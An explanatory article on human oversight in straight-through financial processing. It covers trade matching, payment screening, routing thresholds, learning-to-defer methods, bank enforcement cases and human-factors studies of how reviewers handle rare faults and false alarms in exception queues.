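# Human oversight when people see only the exceptions that automated agents flag

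## How straight-through processing works and where people come in

Straight-through processing means completing a financial transaction from start to finish without a person touching it. A customer or a trading desk enters an instruction once. Software then checks the data, passes it between firms, moves the money or securities and updates the accounts. Some items do not fit, and the software stops them or sets them aside for a person. The industry calls these items exceptions. Banks and securities firms have worked this way for decades, and their operations staff now spend much of the working day on exceptions.

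The financial industry therefore has long experience with a kind of human oversight in which a machine does the work and also selects which parts of it people see. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, now face the same choice about which actions to show a person. What finance has learned about this choice depends on what happens to a transaction and where a person comes in.

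### A share trade

When an investment manager buys 50,000 shares of one company for three pension funds, the trade has more steps than a private investor's purchase, partly because the firm that executes it and the bank that holds the funds' securities (the custodian) are usually different companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the steps briefly in *Thomson Financial Technology Services, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Application for Exemption* (1999), and in more detail in its Federal Register proposal for faster settlement (2022).

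The process starts with execution. The manager pools the three funds' orders into one large order, called a block, and sends it to a broker-dealer, which buys the shares and reports the quantity and price. If that report differs from the order, somebody at one firm has to call somebody at the other.

Next, in allocation, the manager tells the broker how to divide the block, say 30,000 shares to one fund, 12,000 to another and 8,000 to the third. An item can drop out here if the three numbers do not add up to the block, or if the broker has no account on file under one of the names. For each fund, the broker then issues a confirmation that records the security, quantity, price, commission, fees and settlement date.

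The customer's side must then affirm the trade, which means agreeing that the broker's details are right. This can happen in two ways. In the older one, a person at the manager or the custodian reads the confirmation and affirms it if it is accurate. In the newer one, called matching, an intermediary's software compares the broker's trade data with the manager's allocation instructions and, if they agree, produces the affirmed confirmation itself. The SEC noted in 1999 that matching eliminates the separate confirmation, the institution's review of it, and the institution's act of affirming it. With matching, the clerk who used to read every confirmation is involved only if the comparison fails.

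When matching fails, people get involved again. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which owns the central US settlement companies and a large matching service named CTM, calls a trade with no match an "exception" in the glossary of its *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report* for 2025. Staff at the manager and the broker have to work out whose record is wrong, and DTCC has built a chat function into CTM for this purpose.

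The last step is settlement, the exchange of shares for money, which for most US shares takes place as book entries at a DTCC subsidiary. An affirmed trade can still fail to settle. According to DTCC's *The Key to T+1 Success* (2024), a common reason is that one side lacks the cash or the shares, and mismatched instructions are not the usual cause. A trade that nobody affirmed in time can still settle through a separate delivery order, which costs the deliverer about three times as much and the receiver about twice as much. Afterwards, each firm reconciles its books against outside records, which gives it another chance to find discrepancies.

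### What matching compares

Matching catches errors because two firms record the same trade separately. If a broker's clerk types 21,000 where the manager wrote 12,000, the records disagree and the comparison exposes the mistake. The software can do this without rules for what a sensible trade looks like, as long as both firms don't make the same mistake on the same trade. People in different offices working on different systems rarely do.

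The software compares only the fields it has been told to compare, and it flags only differences larger than the tolerance users have set. A commission that differs by a few cents may count as a match. In its final rule on faster settlement, the SEC (2023) therefore asked matching services to explain their matching criteria, including tolerances, in their written policies. The definition of a fault can also change overnight. Until December 2025, clients could leave the place of settlement blank in CTM without consequence. That month DTCC began attaching a warning to the blank field, and it scheduled rejection for September 2026. At the end of 2025, only 55% of clients always filled in the field.

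The two records may also not be fully independent. The manager allocates the shares after hearing from the broker what the broker bought, so part of one record may be a copy of the other. Suppose the manager meant to buy 5,000 shares but typed 50,000. The broker buys 50,000 and the manager allocates 50,000. The records agree because both come from the same wrong order, so the trade goes through without anyone handling it.

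Shared data weakens independence in another way. DTCC's ALERT database holds more than 17 million standing settlement instructions, which specify where a firm wants its securities and cash delivered. DTCC reports that in 2025 ALERT automatically supplied these details for about 98% of broker-dealers' blocks and 89% of institutions' allocations in CTM. This surely prevents many typing errors. But a wrong entry passes to every firm that uses it, and comparing two copies of the same entry won't reveal the error.

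### A cross-border payment

A payment normally has no second record. The bank receives one instruction, from its own customer, and has to check it against rules and lists.

Say an importer in Ohio pays a supplier in Vietnam $80,000. The bank's software first checks that the required fields are filled in, the receiving bank's code exists, and the account number has a valid format. An instruction can drop out of automatic processing because information is missing, or because the customer entered the receiving bank's name and address instead of its code. A free-text remark asking for urgent credit may also stop it, since software cannot reliably act on such remarks. Banks may also set their own limits on automatic handling, which can stop a payment if the amount is very large or the bank seldom deals in the currency. A repair clerk then corrects the instruction or goes back to the customer,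 and banks often charge for this work. Much of the effort to reduce repairs goes into stricter formats. For example, DTCC changed ALERT in 2025 because ISO 20022, the current standard for financial messages, makes the payee's name and address mandatory for cash movements.

Next, sanctions-screening software compares the names in the payment with lists of people, companies and banks that governments forbid the bank to deal with. Names can be spelled in different ways, especially when they come from another alphabet, so the software looks for near matches as well as exact ones. When it finds a match, it holds the payment, and an analyst compares addresses, dates of birth and any other available details before releasing or blocking it.

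If the payment clears the screen, the bank posts it, debiting the importer's account and sending a message to the next bank. Many banks hold no accounts with each other, so the money may travel through one or two intermediaries, each of which runs its own format check and screen. Staff at several firms may therefore review the same payment, for different reasons. The supplier's bank may also stop it if the name on the payment does not match the account. Banks also monitor for money laundering, often after posting, by looking for suspicious patterns across many payments.

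The repair clerk and the analyst both handle items that a machine has set aside, but their work has little else in common. The clerk handles processing exceptions, where data are missing or do not agree. A right answer exists, someone at the customer or the other firm usually knows it, and the item cannot be completed until the clerk has it. The analyst handles compliance alerts, and must work out who the parties really are or what the money is for, even when the data are perfect. Asking may not help, and in many countries a bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has reported a suspicion of money laundering.

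The difference matters most when the software flags nothing. A wrong account number usually comes to light without anyone looking for it, because the payment bounces or the supplier complains. But when a payment to a sanctioned company goes through, neither the sender nor the receiver will call the bank, because both wanted it to arrive.

### From every item to the exceptions

In the 1920s, clerks settled US securities trades on paper in one day. Over the following decades the interval grew to five days, which the SEC, in the Federal Register, attributes to more investors, more trades and more complicated processing. The SEC then began to shorten it. A rule it adopted in 1993 set the standard at three business days after the trade, and an amendment in 2017 reduced it to two. Since 28 May 2024 the standard has been one business day, which the industry writes as T+1.

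Automation made the shorter settlement cycles possible, but it came slowly. In the late 1990s the securities industry drew up a first plan for next-day settlement, which centred on straight-through processing and was estimated to cost $8 billion. The industry postponed it after the attacks of September 2001. In 2004, The Global Treasurer's *Overcoming STP (Stalled Transaction Processing)* gave a rule of thumb that at best 80% of transactions could run from end to end without help. Systems could anticipate and largely correct four-fifths of the remaining exceptions, which left about 4% of all transactions for people. These figures were a trade magazine's guess rather than a measurement, but they give an idea of what practitioners then thought achievable. As late as 2022, according to the Federal Register, some firms were still sending trade details by fax, by email and in Excel files, and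 the customer's side was affirming only 68% of trades on the trade date.

Next-day settlement pushed firms to affirm trades faster. The industry set a deadline for affirmation of 9 p.m. New York time on the trade date. DTCC reported that firms met it for 69% of trades in December 2023 and 73% in January 2024. On 29 May, the day after next-day settlement began, the rate was 94.55% (DTCC, 2024).

The new cycle also gave the people who handle exceptions less time. The move from three days to two had already cut their time for corrections from two days to one, and DTCC estimated that T+1 would leave them about five hours. Much of the work also arrives within a few hours. In 2025, around 72% of blocks reached CTM between 4 and 7 p.m., after the market had closed. A clerk with a mismatched trade at 7:30 p.m. has an hour and a half to find someone at the other firm who can explain it.

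Rule 17Ad-27 requires matching services to keep written policies "reasonably designed" to facilitate straight-through processing and to file a public report on their progress every year. The SEC adopted the rule together with the shorter cycle, and DTCC dates it to the same 28 May. The SEC defines straight-through processing as automation of the entire process from execution through settlement without manual intervention. It gives three reasons why manual work persists: no automated system exists for the task, a firm has not adopted the system available, or the system rejects an input and someone has to resolve the problem.

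The SEC accepts that human intervention is sometimes "necessary or prudent", and Rule 17Ad-27 does not require a service to remove a manual step if that would clearly harm prompt and accurate settlement. But a service that keeps a manual step should explain why it needs the step and start working towards removing it. The rule does not require a service to explain why a step can be done without a person.

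### What the figures for 2025 measure

According to DTCC's second report under the rule, the customer's side affirmed nearly 96% of trades by 9 p.m. on the trade date over 2025. People entered by hand fewer than 0.02% of allocations and fewer than 0.15% of the confirmations that brokers sent to the matching service. On 7 April, during a market upheaval, CTM handled more than 3.7 million transactions, against a daily average of 1.9 million the year before, and DTCC reports no disruption. DTCC says the rate of failed settlements was in line with the old two-day cycle but gives no figure. DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024) gave failure rates for July 2024 of 2.12% for trades that go through the clearing house's netting system and 3.31% for other trades, and called both consistent with the two-day cycle.

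The affirmation rate is the share of trades that both sides agree on by a deadline. The missing 4% includes trades with nothing wrong except that somebody affirmed them late, so it doesn't measure exceptions. Software on both sides can also carry a trade all the way to affirmation, so an affirmation doesn't mean that a person looked at the trade. DTCC reports a lower on-time rate where people affirm by hand.

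DTCC counts an allocation or confirmation as manual if a user enters it through CTM's own screen. If a trader typed the details into the firm's order system and that system forwarded them to CTM, the entry counts as automated. The 0.02% therefore does not measure the share of trades that people handled. The failure rate counts deliveries that did not happen on the due date.

The mistaken order for 50,000 shares counts as a success on all of these measures. The two records matched, so the affirmation came on time, and nobody used the CTM screen. The fund had the cash and the seller had the shares, so the trade settled on its due date.

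The closest published measure of errors is the cancellation rate, which DTCC puts below 0.5% for allocations and confirmations in CTM, except in April, when the rate for confirmations was about 0.7%. But firms can cancel trades for reasons other than mistakes, and they can't cancel because of a mistake they haven't noticed. None of the published figures measures undetected errors. A matching service would struggle to produce such a figure because it has only the two records, which agree when an error goes undetected.

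### Flags, misses and false alarms

In exception-only oversight, people review only the items that a system flags. Another method is to approve every item, as when a bank supervisor checked each paper payment order against what the clerk had keyed in before releasing the payment. A third is to review a sample of items, whether or not the system has flagged them. Firms mix the three. A bank might require a second signature on every payment above a certain amount and leave the rest to its software.

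Under exception-only oversight, people see only the items that a routing rule flags. A routing rule is the written or learned logic that sorts items. Flagged items wait in an exception queue for a reviewer, and the system completes the rest without showing them to anyone.

Any such rule can err by flagging a sound item (a false alarm) or letting a faulty one through (a miss). In the table, which uses invented numbers, a bank processes 10,000 payments, 100 of them are faulty, and the rule flags 300.

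| | Faulty payment | Sound payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Correct flag: 80 | False alarm: 220 |
| **Not flagged** | Miss: 20 | Correct pass: 9,680 |

Two ratios measure how well the rule works. Recall is the share of all faulty items that the rule flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 80 out of 300, or about 27%. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the bank loosens its name matching so that more distant spellings count as hits, recall may rise, but reviewers will have more false alarms to clear.

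The bank can calculate precision from the queue alone, provided its reviewers judge correctly, because they open all 300 flagged payments and find 80 faults. To calculate recall, it also needs the number of faults the rule missed, and those are among the 9,700 payments that nobody opened. If the rule had missed 200 faults instead of 20, recall would be 29% instead of 80%, but the reviewers would still find 80 faults in the same 300 payments and report the same precision. The bank could learn of the difference only from outside the queue, for example through a customer's complaint or by checking some of the payments that the rule had let through.

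## How routing rules decide which transactions people see

Most routing rules share one form. The software gives each item x a score s(x) and flags the item if the score reaches a threshold t:

flag x if s(x) ≥ t

The score can be as simple as the number of empty fields in a message or as complicated as the output of a statistical model. Banks usually run many rules at once, and an item joins the queue if any rule flags it. Which items reviewers see therefore depends on which scores the software calculates and where someone has set each threshold.

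### What each kind of rule can detect

A required-field check stops an item if any mandatory field is empty or badly formatted. It cannot detect a wrong value that is correctly formatted, so a valid account number passes even if it belongs to the wrong supplier.

A tolerance band, such as the few cents by which two records of a commission may differ, lets through any error that falls within it, no matter how often the error recurs. With a tolerance of $1, a fee that is 90 cents too high on each of 40,000 trades costs customers $36,000 without triggering a flag.

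A value limit selects transactions by amount alone. If a bank requires a person to approve every payment of $100,000 or more, its reviewers see the payments on which a mistake would cost most, but the amount is a poor predictor of whether there is a mistake. A fraudster who knows the limit can also send two payments of $60,000 instead of one of $120,000.

Transaction codes label the type of business, such as a salary, a securities purchase or a cash transfer, and the software uses them to select any other rules that apply. A wrong code brings the wrong rules, and if the bank exempts a whole category, everything in it goes through. U.S. Bank similarly left one kind of transfer out of its automated monitoring between 2009 and 2014, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the rules against money laundering. People without an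 account could send cash from the bank's branches through a large money transmitter, and an internal memo listed these transfers among the bank's riskiest products. When the bank later reviewed six months of transfers through the transmitter, it found more than $12 million in suspicious transactions that it had not reported.

A learned risk score is an estimated probability of fraud, produced by a model trained on old cases. The model combines many features, such as the amount, the hour, the age of the account and the customer's earlier payments, and it can pick up combinations that nobody thought to write down. But it has only the features it is given, and it may assign a low score to a new kind of fraud because the old cases contain nothing like it. The old cases are also a biased sample. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a firm can find out whether a purchase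 was fraudulent only if it did not decline it. The model therefore has no outcomes to learn from for declined purchases.

### Name matching

A sanctions screen finds near matches by giving each pair of names a similarity score, often from 0 to 100. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury agency that administers sanctions, has a public search page that does this. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, one algorithm compares the characters in two names and another compares how they sound. The tool scores both the full name and its separate parts, and shows the higher result. It looks for near matches only in the name field, so an identity number has to match exactly. OFAC does not recommend a threshold score and leaves users to choose one based on their assessment of risk.

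Similar spelling is a rough guide to whether two names refer to the same entity. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, took 260 organisation names and 429 addresses from OFAC's lists and compared each with an identical copy, a variant of the same entry, a similar entry for somebody else, and an unrelated one. One common measure of similarity, edit distance, is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into another. For NPC International, one of the names in the study, "NVC International", a different company, is one edit away, while "N.P.C. Int'l", the same company, is twelve edits away. On a similarity scale of 0 to 100, the wrong company scores about 94 and the right one about 29. A screen that used this measure with a threshold of 85 would flag the wrong company, and it would miss the right one unless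 it first removed the punctuation and spelled out the abbreviation.

Allen and Hatfield tried thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95. Raising the threshold increased the conventional algorithms' precision but sharply reduced their recall. Language models available in 2025 gave most of the similar pairs scores near 0 or near 100, so the threshold had little effect on their results. Compared with the best conventional method, the larger models produced 92% fewer false alarms and found 11% more of the true matches, but they were more than 10,000 times slower, at about half a second per comparison. Half of the test pairs were true matches, a far higher share than in a bank's payment stream. The test also left out the names of individuals and covered only ten countries, all of which use the Roman alphabet.

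Name matching cannot flag a party that the payment does not name. In August 2015, Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas, a US subsidiary of Deutsche Bank, processed a $28.8 million payment related to fuel oil in which a sanctioned company in Cyprus had an interest. OFAC (2020) noted when it announced a settlement with the bank that the payment instructions did not explicitly mention anyone on the sanctions list. Staff knew about the company from a phone call and emails, but they accepted a lawyer's assurance that it no longer owned the oil and sent the money on about an hour after the first contact.

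The same settlement covers payments in which the sanctioned party did appear. Between 22 and 30 December 2015, the bank processed 61 payments, totaling $276,742.90, to accounts at Krayinvestbank, a Russian bank on OFAC's list. Each payment contained Krayinvestbank's SWIFT code (an international identifier for banks) and a name and address almost identical to those on the list. Most still went through without anyone handling them.

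The filter failed because of two faults combined. When staff added Krayinvestbank to it, they left out the SWIFT code, which their bank's own procedures required. The bank had also set the filter to send a payment to a person only if there was an exact match, which amounts to a threshold of 100. Either fault alone would probably have done no harm, because the code would have matched exactly if staff had entered it, and the name was close enough to match at a somewhat lower threshold.

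The bank paid $425,600 because of these 61 payments. In 2013 it had settled a case over almost the same mistake, leaving another listed bank's code out of its filter, for $18,900 (OFAC, *Enforcement Information for September 5, 2013*). OFAC gave it credit then for taking "appropriate remedial action". After the second case the bank changed its procedure for adding codes, but OFAC mentions no change to the exact-match setting.

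### What a miss costs and what a review costs

If the score is a probability, a bank can work out the threshold from two costs. Let p(x) be the probability that item x is faulty, R the cost of a review and L the loss from a miss. Letting the item through costs p(x) × L on average. Reviewing it costs R, assuming that the reviewer catches the fault. A review is worth its cost when p(x) × L is at least R, so the threshold is

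t = R / L

If a review costs $5 (R) and a miss costs $10,000 (L), the threshold t is 0.0005, so the bank should review any payment with at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being faulty. If reviewers catch only a share h of the faulty payments they open, the threshold rises to R / (h × L), because each review prevents less loss on average. R should include the cost of delay to customers whose payments turn out to be sound.

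L is much harder to estimate than R. Deutsche Bank Trust's settlement came to about $7,000 per Krayinvestbank payment, while the maximum penalty under the law would have been about $295,000 per payment. With reviews at $5, the threshold could be anywhere between 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 59,000. A bank that thinks it will probably never be caught may use a much lower figure for L than either of these. A penalty also measures what a miss costs the bank, which may be largely unrelated to the harm to anyone else.

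In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 100 are faulty. Its rule flags 3% of payments and has a recall of 90%. Reviewers therefore open 30,000 payments a day and find 90 faults, a precision of 0.3%. The other 10 faults are among the 970,000 payments that nobody opens.

By most standards this is a good rule. One payment in 333 is faulty in the queue, compared with one in 97,000 outside it and one in 10,000 overall. But at five minutes per review, the queue takes 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 people, and nearly all the payments they review are sound.

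The next table shows what might happen if the bank moved the threshold. The last column compares each row with the one above it, except for the first row, which is compared with doing no reviews.

| Share flagged | Reviews a day | Faults found | Faults missed | Precision | Extra reviews per extra fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 60 | 40 | 1.2% | 83 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 75 | 25 | 0.75% | 333 |
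| 3% | 30,000 | 90 | 10 | 0.3% | 1,333 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 97 | 3 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.01% | 300,000 |

The first faults are cheap to find because they have the highest scores. At $5 per review, raising the review rate from 1% to 3% costs about $6,700 for each additional fault found, and raising it from 3% to 10% costs $50,000. The bank should therefore stop at 3% if a miss costs $10,000, but go on to 10% if a miss costs $100,000. This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they open, which is doubtful when 332 out of 333 items are sound.

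### When the number of staff sets the threshold

The cost formula applies when the bank can hire as many reviewers as the threshold requires, but a manager often has a fixed team. Suppose the bank in the example employs 100 reviewers who can each open 96 payments a day, for a total of 9,600, roughly the 1% row of the table. The threshold is then the score of the last payment they have time to open. The bank misses about 15 more faults a day than it would at 3%. Each missed fault costs $10,000 and would have cost about $6,700 to find. The threshold also changes with the workload, so on a busy day the reviewers may not have time to open a payment that they would have opened the day before.

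FinCEN found that from at least 2009 until July 2014, U.S. Bank configured its money-laundering monitoring software to produce a set number of alerts each month. The bank had 22 rules for generating alerts and capped the alerts from the six rules that generated most of them. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. An employee wrote in internal notes that the number of alerts staff worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

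The bank had good evidence of what these caps caused it to miss. Between 2007 and April 2012, it had investigators review samples of alerts from just below the cut-off, which they would not normally have seen. In November 2011, staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests had led to a suspicious activity report, which US banks have to file with FinCEN. If a bank sets its threshold by cost, alerts just below it should be barely worth reviewing, and at a rate of 50% that is true only if a review costs half as much as a miss.

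The bank ended the tests but kept the caps. A later review, largely of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found more than $318 million in suspicious activity that the bank had failed to report because it had suppressed alerts. The bank filed 1,528 reports late.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Under the cost formula, the only decision the machine makes alone is to let an item through. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, considered a more general problem, in which a machine sorts items into classes and may decline to decide. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for handing the item over. If the machine's best guess is right with probability m(x), the average penalty for guessing is 1 − m(x). Under Chow's rule, the machine hands over the item when 1 − m(x) is greater than c. With c at 0.1, it decides only when its best guess has at least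 a 90% chance of being right.

Chow's rule sends people doubtful items, whereas a payment filter sends them suspicious ones. A payment that is 99% likely to be fraudulent leaves little doubt, so under Chow's rule the machine would block it without human review. It would also release a payment with a 2% chance of being fraudulent, although 2% is forty times the threshold of 1 in 2,000 calculated above. The two approaches can be combined if wrongly blocking a payment and wrongly releasing one have different costs. The machine then releases payments below one cut-off, blocks those above a second, and sends people the rest. Allen and Hatfield built a name-matching system that also uses two cut-offs, but sends the cases between them to a language model instead of people. It treats pairs that score below 45 on a conventional measure as different and pairs that score above 98 as the same. This cut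 the average running time with the larger models by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Bad estimates also make missed faults harder to measure. Chow showed that one can calculate a system's error rate from how often it declines to decide at each threshold. By the same logic, a bank could estimate its misses by adding up the fault probabilities of all unflagged payments. In the example of a million payments, correct probabilities for the 970,000 unflagged ones would add up to 10. But if the model assigns almost no probability to a new kind of fraud, those cases add almost nothing to the total, so the estimate leaves out the same faults that the rule fails to flag.

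The rule also ignores who takes over the item. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes it as a special case in which the second decision-maker is always right. Learning to defer, a later family of methods, takes the person's errors into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train one function to predict the answer and another to choose between the machine and the person. If all errors cost the same and asking is free, the best policy is to defer when the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right about the item:

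defer x if P(person is right | x) ≥ P(machine is right | x)

Suppose the machine is 70% sure about a payment, and an analyst gets 60% of such payments right. Chow's rule with c at 0.1 would send the payment to the analyst, but learning to defer would leave it with the machine. If the machine is 97% sure about another payment and the analyst would be right 99% of the time, learning to defer would send it to the analyst. The analyst can be more accurate because people sometimes have information that the machine lacks, for instance from a conversation with the customer.

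Researchers disagree about whether to train the two functions together. Mozannar and Sontag train them together so that the machine can concentrate on the items it will keep, which helps when the model is too simple to handle everything well. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a machine performs worst on the items it usually hands over, which it has to decide itself if analysts are away. This seems a serious drawback for a bank whose queue fills up in the early evening.

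Alves and colleagues also account for how many cases each analyst can handle. Without a limit on workload, a method that always picks the most accurate decision-maker may send every case to the same analyst. Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert, then divides the whole batch to make the expected cost of errors as low as the analysts' capacity allows. In tests on fraud alerts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The tests used synthetic bank account applications and nine simulated analysts, so they provide little evidence about how real analysts would perform. A separate model had already chosen which applications would become alerts, and dividing the alerts differently cannot catch a fraud that this model missed.

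Learning to defer requires accurate estimates of both the probability that the model is right and the probability that the person is right, while Chow's rule requires only the first. To estimate how often the person is right, a bank needs past transactions for which it knows both the person's decision and the correct answer. It must also assume that reviewers will perform as they did in the past, even though a new routing rule changes the mix of transactions they review.

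*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the same framework by letting the system choose both an expert and what extra information to give that expert. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives a deferral rule in a different way and proves it equivalent to Chow's rule.

### Who owns the rule

A supervisor who checked every payment order judged each one while looking at it. With a routing rule, somebody makes most of these judgments in advance by choosing the fields, the list and the threshold. Whoever set Deutsche Bank Trust's filter to exact matches had in effect decided, before any customer sent the Krayinvestbank payments, to release them.

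Prove AI, a software vendor, makes this argument about reconciling accounts. It adds that firms usually define an exception once, to suit the staff they have when the system goes live, and that nobody is responsible for the definition afterwards. The company has no data on how common this is. The enforcement cases are better evidence, but there are only two, and they show different problems.

Staff at Deutsche Bank Trust did not follow the bank's procedure for entering SWIFT codes. Management seems not to have been watching, as OFAC found no sign that any supervisor or manager knew of the problem. Regularly checking the filter against the sanctions list would probably have exposed the missing code.

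U.S. Bank tested its rule, and the people responsible for it knew the results. In December 2009 the head of its anti-money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more reviews. Some employees wanted lower thresholds. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors discouraged them from removing the caps and told them that the regulators knew about the practice. In 2013 the chief compliance officer deleted references to the caps from a draft presentation for the chief executive. Regular reviews of the rule could not have fixed this, because lowering the thresholds meant paying for more investigators, and the managers who could have approved the spending chose not to. FinCEN later imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer,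 for failing to prevent the violations.

U.S. Bank also did not have its monitoring software independently validated. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found in 2008 that the bank had not validated the software. By 2010 the bank had validated it, but had assigned the work to someone whose main responsibilities concerned the same software.

The joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation calls for "effective challenge" of models by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. The people who ran the below-threshold tests at U.S. Bank lacked that influence.

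But the guidance covers only what it defines as models, and the definition excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A learned risk score counts as a model, while a required-field check or a simple value limit does not. Name matching could fall on either side. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the regulators narrowed the definition to reduce the number of systems covered. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, and it is not enforceable. It leaves banks to work out suitable controls for anything outside its scope under their own risk management. A bank could follow the guidance closely and validate its fraud model every year, but never re-examine the value limit that determines which payments need a signature.

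Some routing rules are open to public scrutiny. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/1229* (2018), for example, has an article on tolerance levels for matching settlement instructions. Banks can't publish their fraud and sanctions thresholds, because criminals could then stay just below them. A bank's examiners are therefore the main outside check, and they depend partly on what the bank tells them. At U.S. Bank, compliance employees did not tell regulators about problems with the monitoring unless they specifically asked.

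## What reviewers notice and miss in an exception queue

When an analyst opens a sanctions alert, the screen typically shows the payment beside the list entry it resembles, with the matching words marked. The analyst can see what might be wrong without searching the whole message, but the marking also makes other problems easier to overlook. Suppose the word "Cuba" stops a payment to a furniture shop on Cuba Street in Wellington. The analyst sees that the word is part of a New Zealand address and releases the payment, without noticing that the shop's account number changed last week, which can be a sign of fraud.

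The queue also separates the payment from the customer's other payments. A clerk who handled all of them would have seen eleven go to one account and the twelfth to another. The analyst sees only the twelfth, between alerts about other customers, so the new account number does not stand out. The bank's software may be able to show the earlier payments, but the analyst has to suspect something before looking them up.

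### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguishes two ways people trust an alarm. They show compliance when they act on the alarm and reliance when they take no precautions while it is silent. An analyst complies by investigating an alert in earnest and relies on the filter by leaving unflagged payments alone. Compliance makes sense if most flags are right, and reliance if most unflagged items are sound, so in principle false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses only reliance.

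Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while also watching a gauge. They had to work out in their heads whether the gauge had left its safe range and press a key if it had. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them.

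One group of students worked without an aid. The others heard a synthetic voice whenever an automated aid reported a failure. One aid was perfect, another caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms, and a third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. In the table, d′ measures how well people tell failures from safe readings, and higher values are better.

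| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time if the aid flagged it | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses did not affect compliance, as students with the miss-prone aid reacted to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid. They rightly didn't assume that all was well when the aid was silent, so they watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed.

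False alarms did more damage. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to genuine alarms as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. They also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, which suggests they kept glancing at the gauge, although their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to see the whole system as unreliable.

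In an earlier eye-tracking experiment from the same laboratory, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues similarly found that frequent false alarms drew people's eyes to the raw gauges and away from their other work. Both experiments were small, and in the one with 32 students each faulty aid made only one kind of error, whereas real filters make both kinds.

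An analyst who doubts a bank's filter can't check it the way the students could check their aid against the gauge, because unflagged payments never reach the analyst's screen. Reviewers who see only exceptions therefore have to rely on the filter. False alarms can still slow analysts down and make them doubt the filter, but that doubt won't help them find a payment the filter missed.

Even useless warnings have some influence. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but still responded to uninformative ones at the end. They had particular trouble ignoring a warning built into the display they were judging. An alert screen that marks words inside the payment message has a similar design.

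### When faults are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people who search pictures for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. When they cut the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that psychologists have since found it in searches for letters, road hazards and tumours, and among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

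In the invented bank that flags 3% of a million payments, 90 faulty payments reach the queue each day, about one in every 333 flagged. If reviewers missed 30% of them, they would let 27 through, compared with the 10 that the rule fails to flag.

This also complicates the choice of threshold. The number of faults found is the number of faulty payments, times the rule's recall, times h, the share of flagged faults that reviewers catch. If the bank flags 10% of payments instead of 3%, the queue contains 97 faults instead of 90, but faults make up only about a third as large a share of it. If reviewers catch 70% of the faults when 3% of payments are flagged, they find 63. If h falls below 65% when 10% are flagged, they find fewer than that, even though they open 70,000 more payments a day. Nobody has measured how h changes with rarity in a real payments queue, so a bank that loosens its rule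 can't assume that it will catch more faults.

People may miss rare targets because they can no longer tell them from other items, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from other items, but it made them demand much more evidence, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

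If analysts behave the same way, one who has just closed 300 harmless alerts would still see that a date of birth nearly matches one on the sanctions list, but would be more likely to call it a coincidence.

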